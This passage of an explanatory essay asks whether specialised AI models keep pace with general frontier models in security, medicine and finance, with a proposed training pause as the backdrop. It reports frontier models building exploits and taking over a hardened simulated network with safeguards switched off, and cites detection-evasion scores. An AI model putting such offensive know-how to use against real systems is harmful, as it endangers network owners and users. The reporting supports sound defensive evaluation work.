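# Whether specialised AI models keep pace with general frontier models in security, medicine and biology

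## What is being compared, and why it matters to a pause

General frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them for use in all fields, so the same model can draft a contract, explain a blood test and search a program for security holes. Developers train specialised models for one field or one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein. People who defend against cyberattacks and disease can use either kind and often combine them.

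The choice between specialised and general models would matter more if work on larger general models stopped. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a pause of about ten years on training new frontier models. Two of them explain the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Existing models would stay in use. Could defenders then rely on specialised models to keep improving, or does most of that improvement come from the general models they are built on, so that a pause would stop progress in both?

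### How a model gets its skills

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. The developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and code, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them) to improve the predictions. This is normally the expensive step. It also makes the model general, because the collection covers nearly everything people write about.

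Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, called the base model, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When the examples come from one field, it is called domain training. Fine-tuning can cost very little. *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, an article the security company AISLE published on its own site, cites LoRA Land, a set of 25 fine-tuned add-ons for the small model Mistral-7B. Each cost under $8 to train, and they beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a number of the narrow tasks they were trained for.

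Fine-tuning can change both how well a model does a task and whether it attempts the task at all. General models refuse many security requests because an attacker could send the same ones. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive on security work. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the later GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while its base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%. Switching off the outer filters that screen requests to Sol raised its figure only to 2.0%. Very little of that gap has to come from greater skill. The permissive model is still more useful to defenders, who get nothing from a tool that refuses, but a developer can provide that advantage without building a more capable model.

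Retrieval doesn't change a model's parameters. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. A general model with retrieval over this month's drug-safety notices can answer questions about a drug that reached pharmacies after the model's pretraining ended. A general model can therefore have specialist information without specialist training, and a test that gives retrieval to only one of the models being compared partly measures the effect of retrieval.

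### Four kinds of specialist

The most familiar kind of specialised model is a language model given further training in one field. It keeps its base model's ability to read and write and learns more about that field. One example is IBM Research's CyberPal 2.0, a family of security models with 4 billion to 20 billion parameters. According to AISLE, in a comparison that included frontier models, the 20-billion version came first and the 4-billion version second at matching vulnerability reports to the underlying type of weakness. Some developers instead include the field's text in pretraining from the start, as Bloomberg did with its finance model, BloombergGPT.

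Scientific models work on sequences or structures instead of ordinary language. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, uses a protein's chain of amino acids to predict the shape it folds into. It cannot read a paper or hold a conversation. It was trained on protein sequences and on structures measured in laboratories, so it depends much less on progress in chatbots than CyberPal does. A general model can also run AlphaFold as a tool, as a biologist would, in which case the two are not really competing.

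A purpose-built system is software for one task that wraps one or more models in search, tools, checks and filters. AISLE sells one that finds and fixes software flaws, and it runs on whichever model the customer picks. *System Over Model*, by Stanislav Fort, describes a much simpler one called nano-analyzer, a single Python file that runs a cheap model over an entire codebase. Fort is AISLE's chief scientist, so he has a stake in the idea. In these systems, the software around the model is specialised, but the model itself can be entirely general.

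The distinction between a system like this and a "bare" general model is less clear than it sounds. Claude Mythos Preview is a general model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. To test it, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, first had the model rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the highest rated, and ran the program to confirm or reject suspected bugs. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. Anthropic's team calls this a simple scaffold, and it is, but it already includes search, tools and a filter. A fair comparison between a general model and a purpose-built system has to consider the scaffold around the general model.

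The fourth kind is the specialist derived from a frontier model. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training its general model GPT-6 Astra further for security work, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports. CyberPal was also made by domain training, but GPT-6 Cyber's base model is at the frontier, and only the owner of a closed model like Astra can train it further. "A specialised model beat a general one" could be true of either CyberPal or GPT-6 Cyber, but the implications for a pause would be nearly opposite.

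Small and specialised are also different properties. GPT-6 Cyber is specialised but not derived from a small model, and many small models are general. This affects what can be concluded from one of the better-known results in the debate. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reports that small, cheap open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) recovered much of the same analysis when given the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort gave them the relevant snippets of code, which makes the task a good deal easier. Even if the result holds up in full, the models that AISLE names in its own work, such as GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3, are general, so it would favour cheap general models inside a good system. It would not show whether security training helps. Open-weight models can also be large. AISLE itself points to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

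### Which tasks count as defence

Finding and patching software flaws has seen the most activity recently. Fort's breakdown, which AISLE reproduces, divides this work into several tasks: scanning a large codebase for places worth examining, spotting the flaw in a given piece of code, sorting real reports from false ones, writing the patch, and building an exploit, or working attack. Exploits are useful to defenders because they establish whether a flaw is real and how much damage it allows, but attackers can use the same skill. Carlini and colleagues write that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching also made it better at exploiting flaws, and that Anthropic did not explicitly train it for either.

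OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the page for the company's security programme, describes a longer loop that begins with an inventory of what an organisation runs and ends with proof that a fix worked. The later stages can easily be the slow ones. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. A model twice as good at finding vulnerabilities does not help much, at least until patching catches up.

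Clinical decision support is software that helps a doctor or nurse make decisions about a particular patient, for instance by suggesting diagnoses or warning of a dangerous drug combination. It involves no attacker, but treating patients well is a large part of how a society gets through an epidemic. Countermeasure design comes earlier, when researchers use models to propose vaccines, antibodies or antiviral drugs, which laboratories then test.

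Screening DNA orders is a narrower job, in which companies that manufacture DNA compare the sequences customers order with those of known pathogens and toxins before shipping. This is hard when someone has rewritten a dangerous sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but still works. Finally, outbreak forecasting estimates cases or hospital admissions over the coming weeks so that health services can move staff and supplies in time.

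These tasks use very different data. Software security and much of clinical work consist of code and prose, which pretraining covers in bulk, unlike protein structures, DNA and weekly case counts. So it would be a bit surprising if the comparison between general and specialised models came out the same way for all five, and a win in one field is weak evidence about the others.

### What keeping pace could mean

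The easiest standard for a specialised model to meet is beating its own base model. GPT-5.5-Cyber did this on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI reports that it scored 85.6% against 81.8% for plain GPT-5.5, which is about a fifth fewer failures. This shows only that the extra training added something.

Even this standard gives mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits and, on another of OpenAI's tests, at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse than Sol on an open-ended test that also graded the written report, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a harder exploit-building test with a limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI was evaluating its own products, but it had no obvious reason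 to publish the specialised model's losses, and it recommends the general models as the starting point for most defenders.

A more demanding standard is to match the best general model available at the same time. The LoRA Land add-ons, for example, beat GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but that result does not show how they compare with the general models of 2026. A specialised model may meet this standard without beating its base by much, if the base was already the best general model.

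The hardest standard for a specialised model is to stay level as new general models appear. No single test can measure this, because it depends on the rate of improvement, and general models sometimes improve in jumps. Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier general model, to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Only a month before Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A specialised tool that matched Opus 4.6 at building exploits would have fallen far behind when Mythos Preview appeared.

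Cost per result is a separate measure, because a weaker model that is cheap enough to run everywhere may find more than a strong one that a defender can afford to run only in some places. This cost is easy to miscalculate. Anthropic's team ran Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000, and found a serious 27-year-old flaw plus several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If "several dozen" means about forty, the search cost closer to $500 a finding. AISLE cites 17 cents per vulnerability for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on a benchmark from the security company Semgrep. That figure isn't comparable with the OpenBSD one, because a benchmark has an answer key, whereas the OpenBSD search looked for flaws that careful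 reviewers had missed for decades.

The cost of using a model also includes the time people spend checking its reports, and false positives add to that time. A false positive is a sound case that a model flags as faulty, such as safe code reported as vulnerable, a healthy patient marked as ill, or a harmless DNA order held back. The false positive rate is the share of sound cases that the model flags. When real problems are rare, even a low rate can make most reports false alarms. Suppose 20 of a codebase's 100,000 functions have a flaw, and a model catches 18 of them with a false positive rate of 2%. It also flags about 2,000 sound functions, so fewer than one report in a hundred is real. At half an hour each, checking these false alarms takes around 1,000 hours, so the price of running the model hardly matters by comparison.

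Automatic checks can remove most of this burden in some areas. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects memory errors when a program runs, so a model can test for a suspected bug before anyone reads the report. Anthropic sent Firefox's maintainers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. There is no equivalent check for a diagnosis or a suspicious DNA order.

### Why the answer bears on a pause

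A pause of the kind now under discussion would stop more powerful models from arriving but, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) stresses, leave people free to use today's models as before. Defenders would therefore miss only future improvements, and how much they would miss depends on which kind of specialist does the work. Purpose-built systems could keep improving around existing models, since much of the work is ordinary software engineering. Domain training and scientific models need some training hardware. The October proposal would have manufacturers switch to chips that can run finished models but are of no practical use for training new ones, so much depends on its exceptions; Nautilus' interviewees describe it as a template with several possible versions. Frontier-derived specialists would probably stall soonest because they would get no new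 base model, though developers could keep improving them for a while using the old one. Specialised models that fell behind in the past may have been improving the whole time, only more slowly than general models. A pause would stop those general models from improving, for attackers too if it bound everyone. Defenders would then need to know how fast specialised tools improve without new frontier models.

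## The case that general models overtake specialists

People who expect general models to win often begin with *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training programs by reward). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computing power end up well ahead. Most chess researchers had tried to write human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest, statistical methods beat programs that contained hand-written knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

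Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper. Within one research project, the amount of it available hardly changes, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program, and it helps for a while. Over a slightly longer period, computing power becomes far more plentiful, and a program built around human knowledge is often poorly suited to using it.

Sutton's essay doesn't directly predict that a model trained on everything will beat a model trained on medicine. The winning systems in his examples used general methods but were themselves specialists. The 1997 chess program, for instance, couldn't play Go. Training a model on medicine also fits his recommendation, since it uses computing power to learn from data.

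The extended argument needs two more claims. The first is that skills transfer between fields, so that a model that gets better at reasoning about law and code also gets better at diagnosis. The second is that the developer of a general model can sell it in every field, and so can afford a much larger training run and more frequent new versions than a specialist developer with customers in only one field. By the time the specialist has collected the field's data and trained and tested a model, a new generation of general models may have replaced the ones it set out to beat.

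People who hold this view can accept that specialists once led. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that early, small models such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT clearly gained from pretraining on biomedical text, but that it was unclear whether models trained at a much larger scale still did.

### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg was about as well placed as any specialist developer could be, because its analysts had been collecting and curating financial documents for forty years. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters and a corpus of 363 billion tokens (fragments of words) of financial text and 345 billion of general text. The financial text included news, company filings and web pages dated from 2007 to July 2022. Bloomberg trained the model on 512 graphics processors for about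 53 days and stopped after 569 billion tokens, when the model was no longer getting better at predicting text outside its training data.

*FinGPT* (2023), a paper from a rival project, puts the cost at $2.67 million. It also argues that markets change quickly, so a finance model soon goes out of date, and that retraining it is expensive.

Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg justified building BloombergGPT, a language model specialised for finance, partly by saying that, judging from earlier specialised models, general models could not replace specialised ones. They compared it with three open general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. BloombergGPT came first on four of five public financial tasks and a close second on the other. It averaged 62.5, against 54.4 for BLOOM, which has about three and a half times as many parameters.

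Bloomberg published its paper on BloombergGPT in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. BloombergGPT's training run was already small by the standards of general models. Bloomberg estimated that GPT-3, released in 2020, had used 1.82 times as much computing power.

A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on eight financial datasets and compared it with BloombergGPT and with much smaller models that were each trained for one task. The table gives GPT-4's best result on each dataset. The last two rows show the percentage of correct answers. The others show F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses correct items or reports wrong ones.

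| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about shares | 72.1 | not tested | 72.0 |
| Classifying headlines about commodity prices | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
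| Identifying how two named entities are related | 46.9 | not tested | 56.3 |
| Questions about company reports | 78.0 | not tested | 68.9 |
| The same kind of questions, in a conversation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks where both have scores. BloombergGPT did better only at finding names. Its finance training probably doesn't explain that result, because GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, scored 61.0 on the same task.

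The small single-task models did much better, roughly matching GPT-4 on sentiment and clearly beating it on headlines, names and relations. The best model at finding names was a conditional random field, a simple statistical method for labelling words in sequence, but its performance depended heavily on its training data. Li and colleagues report that it scored 82.7 when trained on similar financial agreements and 17.2 when trained on a general collection.

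GPT-4's clear wins were on questions that require finding figures in a report and calculating with them. When Li and colleagues asked only for the answer to standalone questions, GPT-4 scored 68.8%, almost the same as the fine-tuned model. Asking it to work step by step raised its score to 78.0%, still below the 91% scored by human experts. On problems with more than two steps, even the weaker ChatGPT beat the fine-tuned model by a wide margin. This fits the transfer claim fairly well, since multi-step arithmetic isn't particularly specific to finance.

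The comparison with BloombergGPT is rougher than it looks in the table. Bloomberg never released the model, so Li and colleagues copied its scores from Bloomberg's paper, and their headline dataset had six categories instead of Bloomberg's nine. Those differences couldn't plausibly explain the gaps of 35 and 33 points, though they might explain the four-point gap on headlines.

So the specialist with its own expensive pretraining run fell behind within months, while cheap models trained for a single labelling task kept up. Some security work is also labelling, such as matching a vulnerability report to a type of weakness, a task at which CyberPal beat frontier models.

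### Medical exams from Med-PaLM 2 to o1

In medicine, the specialist model started with a clear lead. Google made Med-PaLM 2 in 2023 by fine-tuning its general model, PaLM 2, on medical questions and instructions. Med-PaLM 2 scored about 86.5% on MedQA, the usual benchmark, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 78.9% at its release in March 2023, or 81.4% with five example questions in the prompt.

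In November 2023 Nori and colleagues raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its parameters. In their method, Medprompt, GPT-4 first writes out its reasoning for a set of practice questions, and the team discards those it answers wrongly. For each new question, Medprompt finds the most similar practice questions and adds them to the prompt, with GPT-4's reasoning, as worked examples. GPT-4 answers the new question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer. With this method GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2, the best specialised model. Med-PaLM 2 had also used elaborate prompting, with up to 44 calls to the model for one question, and Medprompt needed about a tenth as many.

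The team took some care not to tune the method to the test. They held back a fifth of each dataset until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that part. They also used Medprompt on exams in law, accounting and electrical engineering, so the method itself is not specific to medicine. GPT-4 did get medical practice questions to learn from, though. Medprompt is also a small purpose-built system that adds search and voting to a general model, so people who think such systems matter most could reasonably cite this result as support.

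Ten months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave it MedQA with a plain prompt and no examples, and it scored 96.0%. Adding five examples lowered its score. OpenAI had trained into the general model much of what the Medprompt team had built by hand around GPT-4, which is close to what Sutton would have predicted.

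MedQA had been public for years, so a model might have seen the answers. To check this, the team used 275 questions from Japan's national medical exam of February 2024, which took place after o1-preview's training data ended. Without translation, o1-preview scored 98.2%, against 92.7% for GPT-4 with Medprompt. The passing mark is typically around 80%.

o1-preview did worse than GPT-4 on some tests. On one test of clinical knowledge, it scored 93.6%, while GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 95.8%. On practice material for the final step of the US exam, it scored 80.7%, slightly less than the original GPT-4. The authors also had an interest in the outcome, since nearly all of them worked at Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, and one worked at OpenAI.

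### How long a specialist's lead lasts

A very simple model can turn these scores into a time. Let Δ be the specialist's lead in points, r the number of points that general models gain each year, and T the number of years until they catch up:

T = Δ/r

This assumes that general models improve steadily and that nobody retrains the specialist.

On MedQA, without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 78.9% in March 2023 and o1-preview scored 96.0% in September 2024. That is a gain of 17.1 points in 18 months, so r is about 11.4 points a year. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%, which is 7.6 points above plain GPT-4, so T is 7.6/11.4 years, or about eight months.

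GPT-4 with Medprompt passed Med-PaLM 2 in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, as predicted. The match is mostly luck, because the value of r used here comes from scores without special prompting, while Medprompt's gain came from prompting.

Without Medprompt, general models took about twice as long to pass Med-PaLM 2. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 84.4% and still trailed it, but a month later o1-preview beat it by almost ten points. General models without Medprompt had gained about 4 points a year for 17 months, then nearly 12 points in one month. In August 2024, the formula would have predicted that Med-PaLM 2's lead would last until early 2025. That was too long because the formula assumes steady gains, which is a poor assumption even in the example that best suits the argument.

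The estimate also depends on the scale, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The general models' error rate fell from 21.1% to 4.0%, halving about every seven and a half months. At that rate, they would have reached Med-PaLM 2's 13.5% in about five months, instead of the eight estimated from accuracy. Both estimates are under a year, but MedQA is of little use for judging what happened after 2024, because the best scores were already close to the maximum.

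The assumption that nobody retrains the specialist is the easiest to break. Google broke it in 2024 with Med-Gemini, which it fine-tuned on several medical datasets and allowed to search the web. Med-Gemini scored 91.1%, slightly more than GPT-4 with Medprompt, but o1-preview later overtook it too.

If the specialist gains s points a year from retraining, the formula becomes T = Δ/(r − s), and the lead never ends if s is at least as large as r. But s partly depends on r. Med-PaLM 2 was built on PaLM 2 and Med-Gemini on the newer Gemini, so some of the improvement between them presumably came from the better base model. A pause would therefore lower s as well as bring r close to zero.

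### Security skill without security training

Exam questions can't show whether general skills transfer to long practical tasks, but software security provides better evidence. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's security skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work through long tasks without help, rather than to explicit security training.

They also ran Anthropic's models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model caused on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, meaning complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets.

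This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check it. "Not explicitly trained" also doesn't rule out training on related skills. AI companies train their models heavily on programming, and finding a security flaw is close to debugging. Programming is much closer to security than to the structure of proteins, so Mythos Preview is stronger evidence that ability transfers between neighbouring skills than that it transfers in general.

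The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, similarly thinks that cyberattack skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in areas such as autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out well above the trends AISI had estimated for how quickly models' cyber skills double, but AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

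In December 2026 AISI reported a sharper jump. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger protection than its earlier tests and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, a model started on a single machine without login details for the company's systems and had to gain administrative control of the domain that held the company's research.

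Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The cost of a typical successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

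The network was easier to attack than AISI had planned. A configuration error let the models reach internal services that they were supposed to break into first, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. No human defenders were watching, and the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. GPT-5.6 Sol still solved nothing, so these problems don't explain the difference between generations, but they limit what the result can show about real companies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same point in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* and adds that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

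A model can go from failing every attempt at a long attack to succeeding every time without an equally large jump in each underlying skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares both generations on shorter tasks. Average success in simulated network attacks rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra, while success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Small gains matter in a long attack because many steps have to go right. If an attack has 40 independent steps, a model that gets each one right 94% of the time completes about 8% of its attempts, while a model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes about two thirds. Real steps aren't independent, but the example shows how a modest general improvement can greatly raise the success rate on long attacks. Irregular saw no successful attacks on its own fully hardened targets.

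Zero Energy is an attack task. A company could use the same skill to test its own network, but the result doesn't show that Astra is better than a specialised product at detecting an intruder or fixing the weakness. AISI's published comparison also includes no specialised model. It is evidence that r in the formula can be very large, but it doesn't measure Δ.

Open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, according to an AISI estimate cited by Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, whom Help Net Security quotes. For a security model built on an open-weight base, domain training would have to make up that gap before the specialist had any lead.

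### Whether the tests favour general models

Most of the medical and financial evidence comes from exam questions and short public texts, which is probably the most serious weakness in the case. An exam question puts every relevant fact into a paragraph and has one correct answer. It also resembles the textbooks and practice papers that are plentiful in pretraining data. Hospitals and security teams work with incomplete records, often in formats that never reach the public web, and may label them by their own rules.

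Bloomberg's model, BloombergGPT, averaged 8 points above the best open general model on the five public tasks and led by 27 points on Bloomberg's private sentiment tests. On news about companies, it scored 79.6 and the best general model scored 21.0. Wu and colleagues give the example of a headline announcing 10,000 job cuts, which sounds negative but can be good news for an investor. BloombergGPT's largest advantage in predicting text was on company filings, probably because filings usually come as PDFs, which the general models' training data had left out.

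Private data didn't help in every case. BLOOM beat BloombergGPT on most of the internal tests of finding names. BloombergGPT did better when the task also required converting company names to stock tickers, which draws on knowledge Bloomberg has an unusual amount of.

Those large leads were over general models from 2022, and GPT-4 might have closed much of the gap. On the public test of sentiment towards particular companies and topics, BLOOM scored 53 and GPT-4 scored 88. Li and colleagues tested only public datasets, so their results don't show how GPT-4 would have done on Bloomberg's private ones. The security results avoid the problem with exams because breaking into a network is a long practical task, but neither Anthropic's crash experiment nor Zero Energy included a specialised model for comparison.

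## The case that purpose-built systems are enough for defence

People who think purpose-built systems are enough for defence argue that finding and fixing flaws depends mostly on the software and people around a model. On this view, a defender can do it well with a cheap, widely available model some way behind the frontier, even if general models improve quickly. Stanislav Fort, a co-founder of AISLE, which sells such a system, has argued this at the greatest length. AISLE (2026) credits the system with more than 500 CVEs, the public identifiers for confirmed vulnerabilities.

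### The tasks that defenders need

Fort objects to treating AI cybersecurity as one ability. He divides it into scanning, detection, triage, patching and exploit construction, which he says depend on the strength of the model to very different degrees. When he showed cheap models the relevant code, all of them spotted a simple flaw, but their results on a subtler one differed sharply. The ranking of the models also changed from task to task, so he thinks no single model is best for security.

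Fort argues in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that defenders mostly need everything except the ability to build exploits. He explains that an attacker often has to combine several flaws, and fixing any one of them can break the attack even if the defender never works out what the attack was. If an attack needs four particular flaws, and defenders have independently fixed half of all flaws, the chance that all four remain is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

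This reasoning is much less reassuring about flaws that are dangerous on their own. Anthropic's showcase example for Mythos Preview was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an attacker take complete control of a machine without logging in. If defenders have fixed half of all flaws, there is still a 50% chance that one like this remains unfixed.

Triage and exploit construction also overlap. Triage includes judging how severe a flaw is, and Fort accepts that this takes some reasoning about how an attacker would use it. In October 2026 AISLE advertised proof of exploitability as a new feature, in a notice published alongside *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* by Ondrej Vlcek, then its chief executive. Fort's claim is more plausible if it means that defenders rarely need elaborate attacks than if it means that they never need to show an attack would work.

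### What the system adds

Fort lists four inputs to success. Intelligence per token is how well the model reasons for each piece of text it processes. Tokens per dollar and tokens per second measure how much text a defender can process with a given budget and in a given time. The fourth input is the security expertise in the software and in the organisation that runs it. He thinks Mythos Preview is far ahead on intelligence per token, but that the other inputs matter just as much and sometimes more. He doesn't quantify how far one input can replace another.

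His scanner, nano-analyzer, tests the idea in a crude form. For each file, a cheap model first writes a security briefing on what the file does and where untrusted data enters. In a second request, the model looks for flaws, with the briefing and some examples of common memory errors in the prompt. It then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, using search results from the rest of the code, and a final request determines whether to keep it. The model never runs the code or chooses where to look.

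Scanning one file takes about a minute, so a defender who scans 100 files at a time can scan 1,000 in ten minutes. Fort scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. That scan, another of the OpenBSD kernel and all his benchmark runs cost less than $100 in total.

Some of the expertise in the system is routine engineering. GPT-5.4-nano, the scanner's default model, couldn't reliably write its findings in a standard format, so a good part of the program is code for interpreting its output. People also supplied expertise. Hundreds of suspected FreeBSD flaws survived the automatic review, and Fort's team then examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants. Fort doesn't say which models those assistants used. If they were frontier models, a good deal of the hardest judgement in this cheap system came from them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer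 tool curl, told AISLE that the company's findings in curl were "backed up by a team of skilled humans".

### How far repetition can replace intelligence

Fort argues that many adequate searches can find more than one brilliant search that has to guess where to look. Let p be the probability that a model finds a particular flaw in one run. If the runs are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one finds it is:

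P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, ten runs find it 65% of the time and 22 runs find it 90% of the time. If the chance per run is 1%, reaching 90% takes 230 runs.

Repeated runs can be affordable. Fort estimates that GPT-5.4-nano costs about a hundredth as much per token as Mythos Preview. If both models use the same number of tokens per run, 100 nano runs cost about as much as one Mythos Preview run. Those 100 runs would give a 90% chance of finding a flaw that a single run has only a 2.3% chance of finding. At Fort's prices, scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel 22 times would cost less than $2,200.

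False alarms accumulate in the same way. In the earlier example of 20 flaws among 100,000 functions, with a false positive rate of 2%, a model with p = 0.1 would find 18 of the flaws in 22 independent runs and flag about 36,000 sound functions at least once. Keeping only the functions that most runs flag would remove nearly all the false alarms, but also real flaws that only one run in ten finds.

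So repetition with a low p helps only if there is an efficient way other than voting to tell real flaws from false ones. This favours Fort's emphasis on the system, which includes that check. AISLE says its product generates test inputs for suspicious code and tries to crash the program with them.

*System Over Model, Tested* (2026) shows the false-alarm problem on a small scale. A security instructor, who sells a course on building such systems, ran the scanner nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. With Gemma 4 31B, it reported 30 flaws. The instructor read all 30 reports and found one real defect, which wasn't the known flaw the test was designed around.

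The instructor then added a stage where the same model had to trace each suspected flaw back to something an attacker could reach, which cut the list from 30 to 5. When the instructor also supplied the known flaw, the new stage kept it in all five trials. Someone would still have to check five reports by hand, but that is much less work than checking 30.

### When repeated runs make the same mistake

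The formula assumes that every run has the same independent chance p of finding a flaw, but some flaws are harder for a given model to find than others. If flaw i has its own probability pᵢ, the expected share of flaws found in n runs is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all flaws. This share is never higher than what the simple formula gives for the average p, and it can be much lower. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of finding any given flaw in one half of the set and no chance of finding those in the other half. The average p is still 0.1, but 22 runs would be expected to find just under 50% of the flaws instead of 90%, and further runs would add almost nothing.

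antirez, the online name of Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database Redis, argues that this ceiling decides the matter. In his view, repeated runs eventually exhaust the useful lines of reasoning a model can produce, and after that only a more intelligent model helps.

His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. To understand it, a model has to see how a missing check, a number that overflows and a branch of the program that should be unreachable combine. He reports that weak models guess at the missing check and the overflow because both resemble common bugs, without understanding how they combine. Somewhat stronger models guess less, so they are less likely to report anything.

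He invites readers to try this with GPT-OSS-120B. Fort gave the same model top marks for explaining the flaw, but he supplied the relevant function, often with hints such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. Both could be right if good hints turn a flaw that a model never finds into one it finds easily. The model's usefulness would then depend heavily on whether a scanner can produce those hints without knowing the answer.

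Some misses are due to chance. In the instructor's first full scan, Gemma missed the FreeBSD flaw because its analysis described a length check that the code doesn't contain. When the instructor re-ran the scan on that file, Gemma found the flaw 17 times out of 17. The triage stage with GPT-OSS-20B also rejected the flaw at first but kept it in 11 of 14 repeats. Scanning twice would correct most errors like these.

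Other mistakes persist across repeated runs. When Fort asked several models about the repaired FreeBSD code, three models wrongly reported a flaw in all three runs. The usual reason given was that a length could be negative, which the code rules out. More runs wouldn't have helped, and adding another model helps less when both make the same mistake. Fort also writes that some of the OpenSSL flaws AISLE had already discovered were missed by every model he tried in nano-analyzer.

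However, a few runs can't establish that a model will never find a flaw. A model with a 10% chance of finding it on each run would miss it three times in a row 73% of the time.

Probably the best evidence for Fort's view comes from one of these persistent mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B was wrong about the repaired code in all three runs when Fort asked it directly, but right in all three runs inside nano-analyzer. The extra context and review seem to have fixed an error that repetition alone would not have fixed, although six runs on one repaired flaw are limited evidence.

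### Small models, private data and local control

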